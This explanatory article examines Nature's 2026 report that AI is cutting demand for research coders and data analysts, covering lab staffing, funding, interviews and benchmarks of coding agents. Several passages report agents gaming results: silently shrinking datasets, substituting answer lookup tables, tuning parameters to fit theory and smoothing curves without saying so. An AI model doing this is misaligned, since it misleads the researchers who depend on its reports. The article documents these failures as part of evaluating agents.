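# Nature's 2026 report that AI is reducing demand for researchers who code and analyse data

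## Who writes the code and analyses the data in a research group?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is already reducing demand for people who write research code or do basic data analysis, according to many of the researchers interviewed for the journal Nature's *AI is threatening science jobs. Which ones are most at risk* (2026). PhD students, postdocs and assistants without a graduate degree often do this work, and many of them are still learning to be scientists. Whether a group needs fewer of them depends on what work they do, who pays for them and what happens when one leaves.

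### The people in a group

A principal investigator (PI) is the scientist who leads a research group, wins its grants and decides whom to hire. Postdocs, PhD students and research assistants work under the PI. Postdocs hold a PhD and have a fixed-term contract. Research assistants are junior employees or students paid to do research tasks, often before starting a PhD. Some groups also employ a research programmer to write software that the scientists use. The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) counted 312,148 doctoral students and 69,877 postdocs in science, engineering and health in autumn 2024, in its *Survey of Graduate Students and Postdoctorates in Science and Engineering* (2026). Another 35,142 people with doctorates held research posts that were neither postdocs nor faculty positions.

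In *A relational approach to agentic AI in social science research*, the sociologist Thomas Davidson describes a typical small team made up of an assistant professor as principal investigator (PI), a graduate student and two undergraduate research assistants. The undergraduates might help with the literature review and annotate data, which means labelling raw material such as survey answers. The graduate student runs analyses and drafts parts of the paper. The PI may also do some analysis, and writes or edits the final version.

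In other studies, more people share the work. The journal PLOS ONE asks authors to state who did what, using a standard list of 14 roles, and Bianchini and Coroama (2026) collected those statements from 117,211 papers for *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*. The average paper from 2024 and 2025 had 6.2 authors, of whom about 2.5 took credit for curating data or writing software. About four took credit for carrying out the study, a broader category that covers statistical analysis and figures as well as experiments. The statements are self-reported and don't record hours, so somebody who spent a year on the code counts the same as somebody who fixed one script.

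Early-career researchers do most of the hands-on work. Robinson-Garcia, Costas and colleagues (2020), in *Task specialization across research careers*, took contribution statements from 70,694 papers in medicine and the life sciences and sorted authors by years since their first publication. Performing experiments and analysing data were most common among the newest authors and became rarer with seniority. Analysis declined less steeply than experiments, so many established scientists still analyse their own data.

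Many of the people who write research code have little training in it. *It's impossible to conduct research without software* (Crick, 2014) summarised a survey of 417 researchers at 15 research-intensive UK universities, in which 56% developed their own software and 21% had no training in software development. *Survey Reveals 6000+ People Develop and Maintain Vital Research Software*, from the Australian Research Data Commons, noted that coding may not be in the job descriptions of researchers and students. The web page *researcher who codes* describes such people as often self-taught and typically writing scripts, simulations or prototypes for a single project. It contrasts them with research software engineers (a common title for research programmers), who write reusable code, often for several projects.

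In computational fields, where the experiment is a program, a PhD student or postdoc usually sets up the simulation, runs it on a shared cluster and processes the output. Junior researchers usually write the code, although professors wrote most of some long-lived scientific packages.

### How a group pays for them

A PhD student's income can come from the PI's grant, from a fellowship, from teaching or from savings. NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients' primary source of financial support* gives the proportions for people who earned US science and engineering doctorates in 2024. The main source was a research assistantship or traineeship for 42.2%, a fellowship, scholarship or dissertation grant for 23.8%, a teaching assistantship for 19.5% and the student's own resources for 11.3%. (A research assistantship in this sense is a way of funding a PhD student, not the junior job of research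 assistant.)

The main source of funding varies a great deal by field. In engineering, 60.6% relied mainly on research assistantships or traineeships, compared with 15.4% in the social sciences. In mathematics and statistics, 63.1% relied mainly on teaching. This matters for any claim about demand because a PI directly controls only the places that their own grants pay for. An engineering professor who decides that software can do a student's analysis can leave the next assistantship out of the budget, but a mathematics department still needs people to teach calculus.

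Funding can vary even within one group. Seven people designed and ran the experiments for a 2023 microbiology paper, *Evasion of toll-like receptor recognition by Escherichia coli*. Six of them were students, each with a different funding arrangement, including a studentship from a Saudi university, a UK research council award and a self-financed master's thesis.

The eCFR's *§ 200.400 Policy guide*, part of the US federal grant rules, requires universities to recognise "the dual role of students as both trainees and employees", a phrase that also covers postdocs. A PhD student who spends an afternoon debugging code can learn how the method works while producing the result promised under the grant.

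The balance can shift during a PhD. A postdoc interviewed in *Allonymous science*, a study of nutrition research, recalled joining a project that four supervisors had already written: "I just got the data and started analysing." The postdoc later designed and ran a separate study, which took two to three years. Most long careers seem to begin with experiments and data analysis. Robinson-Garcia and colleagues found that these tasks dominated the early profiles of 98% of scientists still publishing 30 years after their first paper, though most of the contribution data behind that figure came from a statistical model.

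A PhD student at Oregon Health & Science University's School of Medicine costs the supporting faculty member $57,678 for the year from July 2026 to June 2027, according to OHSU's *Cost of a PhD graduate student in the SoM FY’27* (2026). This includes a stipend of $41,110, health insurance of $8,443, a minimum tuition charge of $5,088, other student fees of $2,412, and $625 in payroll taxes and similar charges. The total excludes overhead, the percentage that universities add to grants for buildings and administration.

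Other universities divide the cost of a PhD student differently. Emory University's *PhD Funding Rates for Faculty Sponsors by Academic Year* lists tuition of $74,700 for 2026–27, of which the faculty sponsor pays $12,479 and the graduate school covers the rest. Georgia Tech's *Planning Proposal Budgets* tells scientists to request a stipend of $37,500 per student for the same year, rising to $45,500 by 2031–32. In Britain, Cancer Research UK's *Costs guidance for grants* tells applicants to enter PhD students as running expenses rather than staff posts.

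For comparison, the minimum stipend for a first-year postdoc on the US federal scale is $63,480 before benefits. The University of Texas at Austin's *Predoctoral Fellow* advert offered $70,000 for a one-year research assistant post starting in July 2026. PhD students therefore cost less per year, but a PI may get fewer hours of work from them. Virginia Commonwealth University's *School of Medicine (SOM) Proposal Budgeting Tools & Standards* limits full-time graduate students to 20 hours of work a week. In practice, thesis work and grant work overlap so much that the hours are hard to separate.

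In economics, the research assistant post has become a separate career stage, the "pre-doc", which recent graduates take in the hope of entering a PhD programme. In 2013–14 no "star" economics PhD graduates had first worked as an academic research assistant; by 2017–18 a fifth had, according to figures that Huang, Liang and Russel cite in *Survey of Pre-Doctoral Research Experiences in Economics*. PREDOC's *Data Task Review* explains that many employers set applicants a data exercise, which often takes a few hours. Coding and data analysis probably make up more of the pre-doc's work than of any other post in a research group.

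### From a raw file to a published figure

Suppose a group wants to know whether people with more education take a larger part in politics, an example from the political scientist Tom Pepinsky's *Agentic AI and Social Science Research Practice*. The group needs only a modest survey file. Most of the steps in answering the question have a standard name in the Contributor Roles Taxonomy, the list of 14 roles that PLOS ONE uses. *Enhancing, Understanding and Adoption of the Contributor Roles Taxonomy (CRediT)* (Hosseini, Kerridge and colleagues, 2026) gives example tasks for each role.

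The raw data arrive as a CSV file, a plain-text table with one row per respondent, together with a codebook that explains the columns. The first step is data curation, which means checking the file against the codebook and fixing any problems. If the survey firm entered 99 for "refused to answer" and nobody removes those entries, the software will treat those respondents as having 99 years of schooling. Traditionally, a research assistant or PhD student curated the data, and undergraduates labelled any answers that respondents had written in their own words.

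In some fields, someone has to enter the data into a computer before anyone can clean it. The Portal Project, which has studied desert rodents in the southwestern United States since 1977, records its animals every month on paper sheets, which someone then has to type up. *Developing a modern data workflow for regularly updated data* describes the extra checks that keep the record of each individual animal accurate.

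Once the survey file is clean, the PhD student writes a script in a language such as R or Stata, so that anyone can rerun the work later. The script fits a regression, a statistical model that estimates how participation changes with education while holding factors such as age constant. In the taxonomy, writing the script counts as software and fitting the regression counts as formal analysis. If the survey recorded participation on a ranked scale from "never" to "often", the student may need a variant called ordered logit, and has to know which package runs it and how to specify the model. Pepinsky points out that in 2022 nobody could complete these steps without some familiarity with statistical software.

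To validate the result, the student reruns the analysis with different assumptions and checks whether it holds. The PI or a co-author usually suggests several more versions to try. The student then visualises the estimates in a chart and redraws it until the PI is satisfied. In a larger group, a postdoc might do all this instead. One person often does most of the work on a paper. According to the contribution statement in *The changing immune landscape of innate‐like T cells*, by Taheri, Ashhurst and colleagues, a single author performed the research, analysed the data, prepared the figures and wrote the first draft, while two others conceived and supervised the study.

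### Chatbots and coding agents

A chatbot is an AI system that answers in conversation and leaves the user to carry out the steps. A student can describe a survey file and ask for code to fit a regression, but must then paste the code into R, run it and give the chatbot any error message.

A coding agent writes code, runs it, reads the result and corrects itself over many steps. Pepinsky gave survey data to one such agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, and asked for a regression and a plot. The agent examined the file, cleaned it, fitted the model and saved the figures, but made mistakes interpreting the results.

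The difference matters considerably for staffing. A group that uses a chatbot still needs somebody who knows enough to run the code, but a group with an agent may not, at least for the steps that the agent gets right. Davidson says the shift from copying and pasting to using agents happened only in the past couple of years.

### Tasks, jobs and posts that nobody advertises

A job is a set of tasks, such as cleaning a survey file, that one person does for pay, and the tasks are usually more varied than the job title suggests. J-PAL's *Pre-doctoral Researcher* advert, for a post at a poverty research centre in Cambridge, Massachusetts, lists cleaning data sets and running analyses in Stata or R, but also grant applications, ethics paperwork, literature reviews and help with drafting papers. If an AI agent took over the first two duties, there would still be a job, though perhaps a smaller one,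 and a PI with two such assistants might decide that one was enough.

The tasks can also change while the post stays. *Predoc in Economics and AI 2026* (2026), another advert for a research assistant, still lists mastery of Stata and Python as essential, and adds that expertise with AI coding agents is "highly desired". This suggests that an employer may want both a person who can code and an agent, though one advert cannot show which outcome is more common.

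Demand for researchers here means the amount of human research work that groups want to pay for at a given wage. It can fall without anyone being dismissed. Fortune reports that companies have been freezing thousands of planned roles that they expect AI to fill. Research groups can do the same even less noticeably, because most of their junior posts expire anyway. A PI can choose not to replace a postdoc whose contract ends, or can budget for one PhD student in a grant proposal where the last proposal had two.

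Layoff counts will miss all of this. Vacancies, PhD admissions and grant budgets are better evidence, but they rarely record the reason for a change. A PI may take on one fewer student after losing a grant or after starting to use a coding agent.

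## What did the researchers tell Nature?

Usually only the principal investigator knows why a group has hired fewer people. To find out which science jobs AI threatens most, Nature spoke to more than four dozen researchers in academia and industry who use AI in their work. Many said that demand for coders and basic data analysts was already falling.

Nature published the article on its website on 21 February 2026, according to *AI浪潮下,哪些科研岗位会受到冲击* (roughly, "Which research posts will the AI wave hit?"), Liu's (2026) detailed summary for the Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily. Some later references give the date as March, but the article must have first appeared earlier because Liu's summary was online by 26 February.

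Accounts also differ slightly on the number of interviewees. Nature reports "more than four dozen", or over 48, while Liu writes of "40-odd" AI users, probably rounding. Liu paraphrased most of the interviewees in Chinese, so it is hard to be sure how strongly they expressed their views in English.

### Work that AI already does

Xuanhe Zhao, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Nature that AI is making certain junior jobs obsolete, for instance in computer modelling, because it does the work "much better than entry-level scientists". "It's happening now," Zhao said. In engineering, computer modelling often means simulating how a part will bend or heat up before anyone makes it, and setting up these simulations is a common early task for students.

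Zhao makes one claim about performance and another about jobs. Anyone can check the first by giving the same modelling task to an AI system and a new PhD student. The second doesn't automatically follow from the first. A group may keep a student who is slower than the software because a fellowship pays the stipend, because somebody has to check the software's output, or because the student is there to learn.

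Some academic labs used to hire programmers specifically to write software packages for research. Brian Hie, a computational biologist at Stanford University, said that AI had made this kind of work a thing of the past. Other labs run these packages on their own data, so the software has to handle files that its writer never saw. If Hie is right, AI has taken over some of the harder research programming as well as the one-off scripts that students write for a single paper. However, Hie was describing a type of work, and Liu gives no example of a lab that dismissed its programmer.

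Liu writes that the interviewees agreed unanimously that AI was affecting the scientific job market most sharply through its ability to write code and process data. Nature's opening refers only to "many" and makes a different point, that demand is falling. Both accounts could be accurate, because someone can believe that AI affects coding jobs more than any others and that the effect is still small.

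### Posts that groups did not create

Liu reports that AI has begun to slow the creation of new posts, even without large-scale layoffs. A computational biologist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison said that anyone in that position who set up a lab five years earlier would have hired a research programmer. Now that AI can handle heavy coding, the biologist said, such a hire may no longer be necessary.

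Interviews are particularly good at finding cases like this, because the person who made the decision can describe it and give the reason.

But the example is hypothetical. The biologist imagined a lab founded five years ago and said only that a programmer may be unnecessary today. Liu also doesn't say what would happen to the programmer's salary. If the lab spent the money on another postdoc, it would have as many researchers as before, and demand would have moved from one kind of researcher to another.

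Nanshu Lu, a materials engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said her team had become more cautious about hiring graduate assistants and postdocs because funding was uncertain and AI could take on some of the work. Her remark matters more for the size of the effect than the two remarks about programmers, because there are far more PhD students and postdocs than research programmers.

The two reasons would be difficult to separate, perhaps even for Lu. Suppose a group would once have hired three people and now hires one. The PI might attribute one lost post to money and the other to AI, but the causes may depend on each other. With a secure grant, the PI might have hired all three and used AI too. With an insecure grant and no AI, the PI might still have hired all three because the analysis had to get done. In that case, the posts were lost only because both causes were present, and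 there is no correct answer to how many were lost to AI alone.

### Who the interviewees thought was safe

The researchers generally thought that hands-on experimenters and senior scientists who run projects were safe for now. Some warned that AI was catching up in these areas too.

The argument that AI threatens experimenters less is based on the limits of robots. Automated laboratories still struggle with many delicate tasks, Liu writes, and even more with interpreting complicated results. Jonathan Oppenheim, a quantum physicist at University College London, expected AI to have little effect on experimenters' work for quite some time. Liu also mentions a University of Virginia study which found that scientists kept using laborious methods to image proteins after the AI program AlphaFold 2 could predict their structures.

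Most interviewees thought that AI could not yet do the higher-level parts of science that call for a senior scientist's judgement, such as deciding which idea to pursue. Oppenheim often asks AI to act as a peer reviewer and finds its criticisms useful, but said that it could not come up with a truly new insight. Karu Sankaralingam, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, thought that the best way to find a research direction was for a person and an AI system to work on it together. A person has to write the prompts (the instructions given to the system) and can also catch hallucinations (outputs that it has made up).

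Sankaralingam's argument supports keeping very few posts. It shows that a project needs at least one person to write prompts and check the answers, but the PI could be that person. The argument would still hold if a group shrank from six people to two.

Anton Korinek, an economist at the University of Virginia, disagreed that seniority offers much protection. Korinek expected jobs made up of "purely cognitive tasks" to go first, and said these are closely tied to scientific research. On this view, senior posts that mostly involve thinking are vulnerable too. Korinek predicted that AI would affect mathematicians within the following year, but people in mathematics disputed this.

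Most of the interviewees seem to have expected junior people to be at risk and senior people to be safe, whereas Korinek's criterion is whether a job needs manual work. By that criterion, a professor of theoretical physics is more exposed than a technician who prepares cell cultures. Professors may have found the ranking by seniority more plausible because it favours them. Korinek's statement is a forecast from a general principle, so it is weaker evidence of what groups were doing in early 2026 than Lu's description of her own team.

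Oppenheim and Sankaralingam are the main dissenters in Liu's account, but neither they nor anyone else quoted there disputes the claim about people who code and analyse data. The researchers may all have agreed with it, or perhaps a PI who had noticed no change in hiring would have given the journalist little to quote.

### The worry about training

Some of the scientists warned that research would suffer in the long run if undergraduates, graduate students and technicians no longer got enough lab experience, because people reach senior posts through these junior roles. Claus Wilke, a computational biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said that groups could now get more output for less money, but that this might interrupt the supply of trained scientists.

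Wilke predicts a shortage, but also says that output is already cheaper. The worry about a shortage only makes sense if groups really are getting work done with less help from junior people, so Wilke's comments give the main claim a little support. Wilke is uneasy about the result and has no obvious reason to exaggerate the savings.

### The translators

The only employment-related figure in Liu's account concerns translators of scientific texts. The science and technology division of the American Translators Association lost 26% of its members in less than two and a half years as AI translation spread. A translator in North Carolina who used to translate clinical trial documents now works as an interpreter between doctors and patients. The translator said some former colleagues had turned to delivering food.

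Liu introduces this as evidence that AI has already put people in science-related fields out of work. The evidence is weaker than that because the figure counts only members of one division of a professional association. A translator can drop the membership and carry on translating, or keep it while losing half their income. Membership figures for the association's other divisions would help. If those divisions also lost a quarter of their members, the cause could be AI, which affects legal and literary translators too, or a rise in fees. Economists have measured the effect of machine translation on translators' employment more directly.

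Even a reliable figure for translators would be a poor guide to the effect on research groups. Many translators are freelancers paid by the document, so a client can switch to software for the next one. A PhD student usually has a place for several years and writes code alongside many other duties. If AI reduces demand for both, translators will probably lose work sooner.

### How much can interviews like these show?

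Nature chose people who use AI in their work. Suppose there are 1,000 PIs, of whom 400 use AI, and 100 of those users have cut back on hiring because of it. A journalist who interviews only users would find that a quarter have cut back, but the share among all PIs is a tenth. The gap could be wider if people with a striking story are more willing to talk to a journalist.

There was still a good reason to interview AI users, because somebody who has never tried a coding agent can't say whether it would do a student's work. The choice suits an article about what AI can change in a lab, and is a problem only if readers take "many" of the interviewees to mean many scientists.

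The word "many" is also vague, since it could mean 15 of the interviewees or 40. But a precise count would not have helped much. If Nature had drawn 48 PIs at random and exactly half had reported lower demand, the usual margin of error would be about 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 64%. That calculation requires drawing names at random from a list of everybody in the population, called a sampling frame, so it can't be done for people picked by a journalist.

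Nature's opening and Liu's summary together quote or paraphrase eight researchers. Seven are at universities in the United States, including two at the University of Texas at Austin and two at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and one is in London. All eight are faculty members, and none is a PhD student, a postdoc or a research programmer. Nature also spoke to people in industry, but none of the eight works there.

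Faculty members know whom they hired, but they know less about what happened to the people they decided not to hire. A programmer who can't find a post in an academic lab may get a better-paid one at a company without the PI ever hearing of it. A PI may also underestimate how much of the saving depends on the remaining PhD students, who have to check the AI's output.

*Do early career researchers consider AI as an opportunity or a threat?* (2026) is a useful comparison with Nature's article. It is part of a long-running project called Harbingers and draws on conversations in 2025 with more than 60 early-career researchers in six countries. Its abstract calls this a "convenience sample", meaning people the interviewers could easily reach. It therefore has the same basic weakness as Nature's interviews, and a percentage from either would mean little. But the project's researchers interviewed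 the people whose posts are in question, and because the project is longitudinal, they can compare answers between rounds, whereas Nature's article is based on a single round of interviews.

Liu's summary contains no vacancy counts, payrolls or lab budgets, so the claim about demand rests on what people said. Their statements show that some PIs believe AI has reduced their need for junior staff. They also show which tasks are involved and how the reduction happens, which is mostly by groups not creating new posts. Since the statements came from scientists in several fields, one unusual lab is unlikely to explain them all.

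The interviews can't show what share of groups have cut back, how many posts have gone, or whether overall demand for researchers has fallen. To find out, somebody could take a random sample of PIs from a funder's public list of awards and ask how many students, postdocs and programmers each budgeted for in their last two proposals, and why the number changed. The budgets would show the size of the change, but the PIs would have to explain it, and some, like Lu, would have trouble separating the effect of AI from that of funding.

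### What retellings have added

Claims about the article have tended to grow stronger as other outlets repeated them. Liu, for example, calls it a "study" that investigated 40-odd users of AI. The article is journalism, but the mistake is easy to make because Nature also publishes peer-reviewed research. It matters because readers expect a study to have a method that supports general conclusions.

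Nature's photo caption states as fact that AI systems "are already taking work from human data analysts and research coders". The text beneath it only attributes an equivalent claim to many of the interviewees. The caption refers to work, however, and a person can lose some of their work to AI without losing their job.

Some AI news websites have credited the article with findings that wages are stagnating for the remaining analysts, that funders have grown reluctant to approve grants for human assistants, and that PIs have replaced small teams of analysts with a single AI system. Liu goes through the article's interviewees one by one and reports none of this. The wage claim would need pay data from before and after groups adopted AI, and the grant claim would need evidence of what funders decided and why. Lu mentioned uncertain funding as a separate reason for caution, but never suggested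 that funders were refusing to pay for people because of AI.

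## How well can AI do this coding and analysis?

Most researchers who test coding agents use benchmarks, which are sets of research tasks with known answers, and count how many tasks the agents get right. They don't compare the agents with new PhD students, which would test Zhao's claim directly. The best scores on the 2026 benchmarks described here range from 30% to 98%. Agents did best on short, fully specified tasks and worse on long ones that began with raw data.

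### What a coding agent does with a data set

A coding agent consists of a language model, which produces text, and a harness, an ordinary program that lets the model use a computer. The model writes a command, and the harness runs it and returns the output as text. This cycle repeats until the model writes a final report. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (Zhang, 2026) adds that an agent can also query databases, search the web and start further agents to work on separate tasks in parallel.

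Suppose an agent has to answer Pepinsky's question about education and political participation from the survey file. It lists the files in the folder, opens the codebook and prints the first few rows of data. It then writes a script that loads the data, removes the misleading 99s and fits a regression. The first run stops with an error because some rows of the education column contain "12 years" instead of the number 12. The agent reads the error, adds a line that extracts the number and runs the script again, which now produces a table of estimates. It might then check the sample size, repeat the analysis with different assumptions, draw a chart and write a summary.

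*Thoughts on AI in academia* describes how Sasha Gusev, a statistical geneticist, tried two agents on student projects and found many mistakes in their working notes. One agent kept using an option that a common program doesn't have. But when a command failed, the agents tried another option, another software library or a smaller data set until something worked. Gusev thought this persistence was enough to produce sophisticated results.

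A person still has to make several decisions in the survey example. If the file includes questions about voting, donating and protesting, someone must choose which of these count as taking part in politics. Dropping people who refused to state their education could bias the result, so someone must also judge whether they differ from those who answered. If the instructions leave these choices open, the agent will usually make them itself.

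Zhang argues that decisions like these occur at every stage of research, so a scientist can't simply hand over the analysis stage and keep the rest. Tasks are easier to delegate if somebody can write down the rules for them, as with fitting the regression, and harder if they depend on unwritten knowledge of the field, such as knowing that respondents in one country misread the question about protests. Zhang doesn't test this framework, but it fits the errors that other researchers have found.

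### Loud and silent failures

*AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) tested six AI models on 40 statistical tasks in Stata, R and Python, running each model both as a chatbot and as an agent. The success rate was 84% for chatbots and 97% for agents, and letting the chatbot revise its script was enough to achieve most of that gain. An agent's run cost 3.4 times as much as a chatbot's, but each additional correct answer cost only $0.02 to $1.13, depending on the model.

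Most of the remaining errors were silent failures, in which a script runs without an error message but returns a wrong value. Agents removed only about half of these, compared with almost all of the loud failures, in which a script doesn't run or doesn't return every result.

This pattern arises because an agent gets an error message when its code fails, often with the line number, but no message when an estimate is wrong. The agent may detect an absurd value, which is probably how it avoids some silent failures, but nothing prompts it to recheck a wrong value that looks plausible.

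In *Is bioinformatics doomed?*, Tommy Tang, a director of bioinformatics who uses Claude Code almost every day, describes a silent failure. The AI was comparing gene activity in tumours with gene activity in healthy tissue. Drug developers look for genes active only in tumours, because a drug aimed at one should spare healthy cells. The tumour data came from a public collection called TCGA and the healthy-tissue data from another, GTEx.

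Each gene in such files has an identifier that can end in a version number. The tumour file might list a gene as ENSG00000012345.4, with an activity of 50, while the healthy-tissue file lists the same gene as ENSG00000012345.6, with an activity of 48. A script that merges the files by exact identifier finds no healthy-tissue value for ENSG00000012345.4 and leaves a blank, which the next line of code fills with a zero.

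The script then compares the two activities, commonly by adding 1 to each value to avoid dividing by zero and taking the base-2 logarithm of their ratio. With the correct values, this is log₂(51/49), or about 0.06, so the gene is almost equally active in both tissues. With the false zero, it is log₂(51/1), or about 5.7, so the gene appears to be 51 times as active in tumours and goes near the top of the list of drug targets.

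No step in this process produces an error message. Files often contain some genes that don't match, and zero is an ordinary value for gene activity. The result is also what the researcher hoped to find. Chatomics' *AI in pharma* (2026), an issue of Tang's newsletter, describes a target list with "sky-high tumor expression and zero in normal". Somebody could catch the mistake by counting how many genes matched, or by noticing a zero for a gene that every healthy cell uses. Removing the version numbers before the merge would fix it, and Tang says such fixes took minutes once a person had noticed the problem.

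An agent can also fix an obvious error in a way that introduces a hidden one. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Execution*, studied 30 long attempts by agents to reproduce machine-learning experiments. They report that agents often, without saying so, cut the size of a data set, shortened the training or replaced a broken component with a lookup table that already held the answers. In one of their illustrations, a program runs out of memory and an agent shrinks the images from 256 × 256 pixels to 64 × 64. The program then finishes and prints a believable score, but the smaller images make it a different experiment.

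A clean run is evidence that an analysis is correct only if correct code is more likely to run cleanly than incorrect code. In Galiani and colleagues' study, chatbots failed on about 16 tasks in 100 and agents on about 3. If nearly all of the agents' failures were silent, meaning that the code ran but the answer was wrong, the chatbots must have had about 6 silent failures and 10 with visible errors. A clean run from a chatbot would then raise the chance of a correct answer from 84% to about 93% (84 out of 90). A clean run from an agent would leave the chance at about 97%, because almost all the wrong scripts ran cleanly too. Agents are more accurate, but the fact that their code runs adds almost no evidence that the analysis is correct.

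### From single analyses to whole studies

The econometric tasks were short, but a published paper contains many analyses, so errors add up. *SocSci-Repro-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce social science findings. According to a summary of the paper, Claude Code got 93.4% of individual tasks right, but got every task right in only 78.0% of papers. OpenAI's agent, Codex, got 62.1% of tasks right and 35.8% of papers entirely right. Codex crashed or produced no output on 17.8% of tasks, whereas Claude Code never did.

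Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents could reproduce the results of 48 papers using only the data and a description of the methods, which is close to what a PI might give a research assistant. The agents did not see the papers, their results or the original code, and having the code would have made the task easier. They could largely recover the published results, although performance varied substantially between models and between papers.

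*Putting AI agents to the test with Galaxy* (Qiu, Lyra and Goecks, 2026) tested agents running four different models on 160 fairly short bioinformatics tasks. The agents wrote their own code half the time and otherwise used Galaxy, a platform with thousands of ready-made analysis tools. Accuracy was about the same with both methods. A group that worries about unreviewed code could therefore have an agent use established tools instead, though the agent might still choose the wrong tool or settings.

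Kosmos, which Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues introduced in November 2025, was an early attempt at something larger. Given a data set and an objective, it ran many agents for up to 12 hours and wrote reports on what they found. Scientists checked 102 statements from three reports and judged 79.4% of them accurate. The figure was 85.5% (47 of 55) for statements from data analysis but only 57.9% (11 of 19) for statements that combined the analysis with the literature. The second percentage is very uncertain because it is based on so few statements, but Pepinsky's agent also went wrong in interpretation.

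Outside groups who worked with Kosmos estimated that one run did work that would have taken them about six months. Mitchener and colleagues' own estimate was 4.1 months, assuming that a person takes 15 minutes to read a paper and two hours to do each analysis. In that estimate, reading 1,500 papers takes more than half the time, and the 166 analyses take less than two months. A PI would rarely pay anybody to read 1,500 papers for one project, so the saving in salaries would be smaller than either estimate suggests.

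The Kosmos results are now more than a year old. Edison Scientific's *Introducing Edison Analysis* reported that the company's data-analysis agent, which was also available to Kosmos users, scored 46% on BixBench, an earlier benchmark of short biology analyses. On a sample of the same tasks, the agent nearly matched a panel of bioinformatics experts, so a score below 50% can be close to what trained people achieve on such tests.

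The company's researchers have since made the test much harder. *BixBench3* (Koch, Wassie and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the raw data from 20 published biology studies, averaging 67 gigabytes per study, with a research objective and a description of the methods. The agents had to produce 138 files, such as tables of genes whose activity had changed, and a program compared these with the published versions. GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of 13 models, at 48%. Koch and colleagues note that agents can now carry out many analyses in sequence, whereas a year earlier similar analyses challenged them individually.

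Models struggled with large datasets, and their average score was only 10% on studies with more than 100 gigabytes of raw data. They also did worse on files that were three or more steps away from the raw data, perhaps because an early error had more chances to spread. In many of the worst attempts, the model stopped too soon or repeated a command that had already failed. Some lost marks had little to do with biology. Claude Opus 5, for example, would have scored higher than 41% if it had not put some files in the wrong format on three of the studies.

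In *OmicsBench*, Shaked and Nagisetty (2026) used a setup more like supervision, dividing each of 97 bioinformatics projects into steps and giving the agent one step at a time. Average scores for 12 models ranged from 0.43 to 0.57 out of 1. When the agents learned that an answer was wrong and could try again, scores rose to between 0.54 and 0.67, although some of the gain may have come from guessing.

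The agents' most common fault in OmicsBench was returning far too many or too few results. An agent might list a fixed number of top genes for every group when the task called for something else, or test only genes it had thought of itself instead of the whole data set. In these cases the agent had the right instructions and didn't follow them, so careful instructions from a PI won't prevent every error. Zhang's distinction between written rules and unwritten knowledge doesn't account for these failures.

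The top score is lowest on Terminal-Bench-Science, a Stanford-led collection of 70 workflows from researchers' own work. Claude Opus 5 completed 30% and GPT-5.6 Sol 22.4%. The organisers chose challenging workflows, so agents would probably complete a larger share of a typical week's work in a lab. But OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that tests built from published figures may be too tidy, missing the failed experiments and ambiguous images that scientists deal with every day.

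BixBench3, OmicsBench and Terminal-Bench-Science all tested models such as Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Newer models came out in September 2026 and would probably score higher. None of the three benchmarks gives a score for PhD students, who might well struggle with 100 gigabytes of raw data and a page of instructions. The results show that a PI can't hand a whole study to these models and trust what comes back, but they don't show that a student would do better.

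### Projects for new graduate students

Physicists have tested AI on work that is closer to what a student does. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations from experts in theoretical physics. Most contributors took a problem from one of their recent papers and changed it enough to give a new answer. One problem adapts a published calculation about black holes in five dimensions to four. A typical problem would take a world expert a day or less, and an expert in a neighbouring field considerably longer. Supervisors often give this kind of exercise to students starting research.

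GPT-6 Astra, running in Codex with web access, got 49 of the 50 right at an average cost of $2.33. Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the weakest of the five agents got 21. GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to have made several more mistakes, but the experts rechecked, found subtle errors in their own solutions, and confirmed that the agent had been right.

A student who did this well would be exceptional. However, every problem had a definite numerical answer, and in a real project somebody first has to turn a vague idea into a calculation with such an answer. Each agent also attempted the full set only once in each condition, so a second run might give a slightly different score.

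Matthew Schwartz, a physicist at Harvard, tried a longer project in December 2025 with an older model, Claude Opus 4.5. *Vibe physics* describes how Schwartz supervised the model through a particle-physics calculation suitable for a second-year graduate student, using only written instructions and never editing the files directly. Asking for the finished paper in a single request had failed with every leading model, so Schwartz had the models draw up a plan of 102 smaller tasks.

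After three days there was a 20-page draft that looked professional, but Schwartz read it closely and found that Claude had adjusted parameters to make the plots agree with the theory. It had also left out one source of uncertainty because the effect seemed too large, and smoothed a curve to make it look better. Worst of all, the formula the whole paper depended on was wrong, because Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz needed hours to identify this error, but Claude corrected the formula and recalculated the results after one short instruction.

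In TheoPhysEval, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 made a similar mistake when they used the published five-dimensional formulas for the black hole problem without changing them to four dimensions. GPT-6 Astra avoided the mistake, so the best models may now be less prone to it, at least in calculations that take an expert about a day.

Schwartz finished the paper in two weeks. By Schwartz's estimate, the same project would have taken three to five months alone without AI, or one to two years with a second-year student. The student would therefore have slowed the work down, which suggests that supervisors take on such students partly to train them.

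Gusev's trial covered more projects in less depth. Gusev wrote up nine ideas for PhD rotations, the short placements that students do before choosing a lab, and gave each to Codex with GPT-5.5 and to Claude Opus 4.7. The models took about 15 minutes per project and cost about $60 in total. Gusev would have been impressed if a graduate student had produced any of the 18 results after one or two months of full-time work.

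Most of the solutions were simple, and some took shortcuts that departed from the instructions. Two used an existing method that Gusev hadn't considered, and it worked very well. This is one expert's opinion, though, and Gusev says only that nearly all the programs would "probably" run on real data. Schwartz's first draft also looked impressive before anyone checked it.

### Research software

Tang's experience gives some support to Brian Hie's remark to Nature that labs no longer need to hire programmers to write research packages. With about eight hours of prompting, Tang converted BETA, a tool for analysing gene regulation, from an obsolete version of Python to a current one and published it for others to use. Tang did the same for a second program, ROSE2, and cut the time for one large analysis from about nine hours to 12 minutes.

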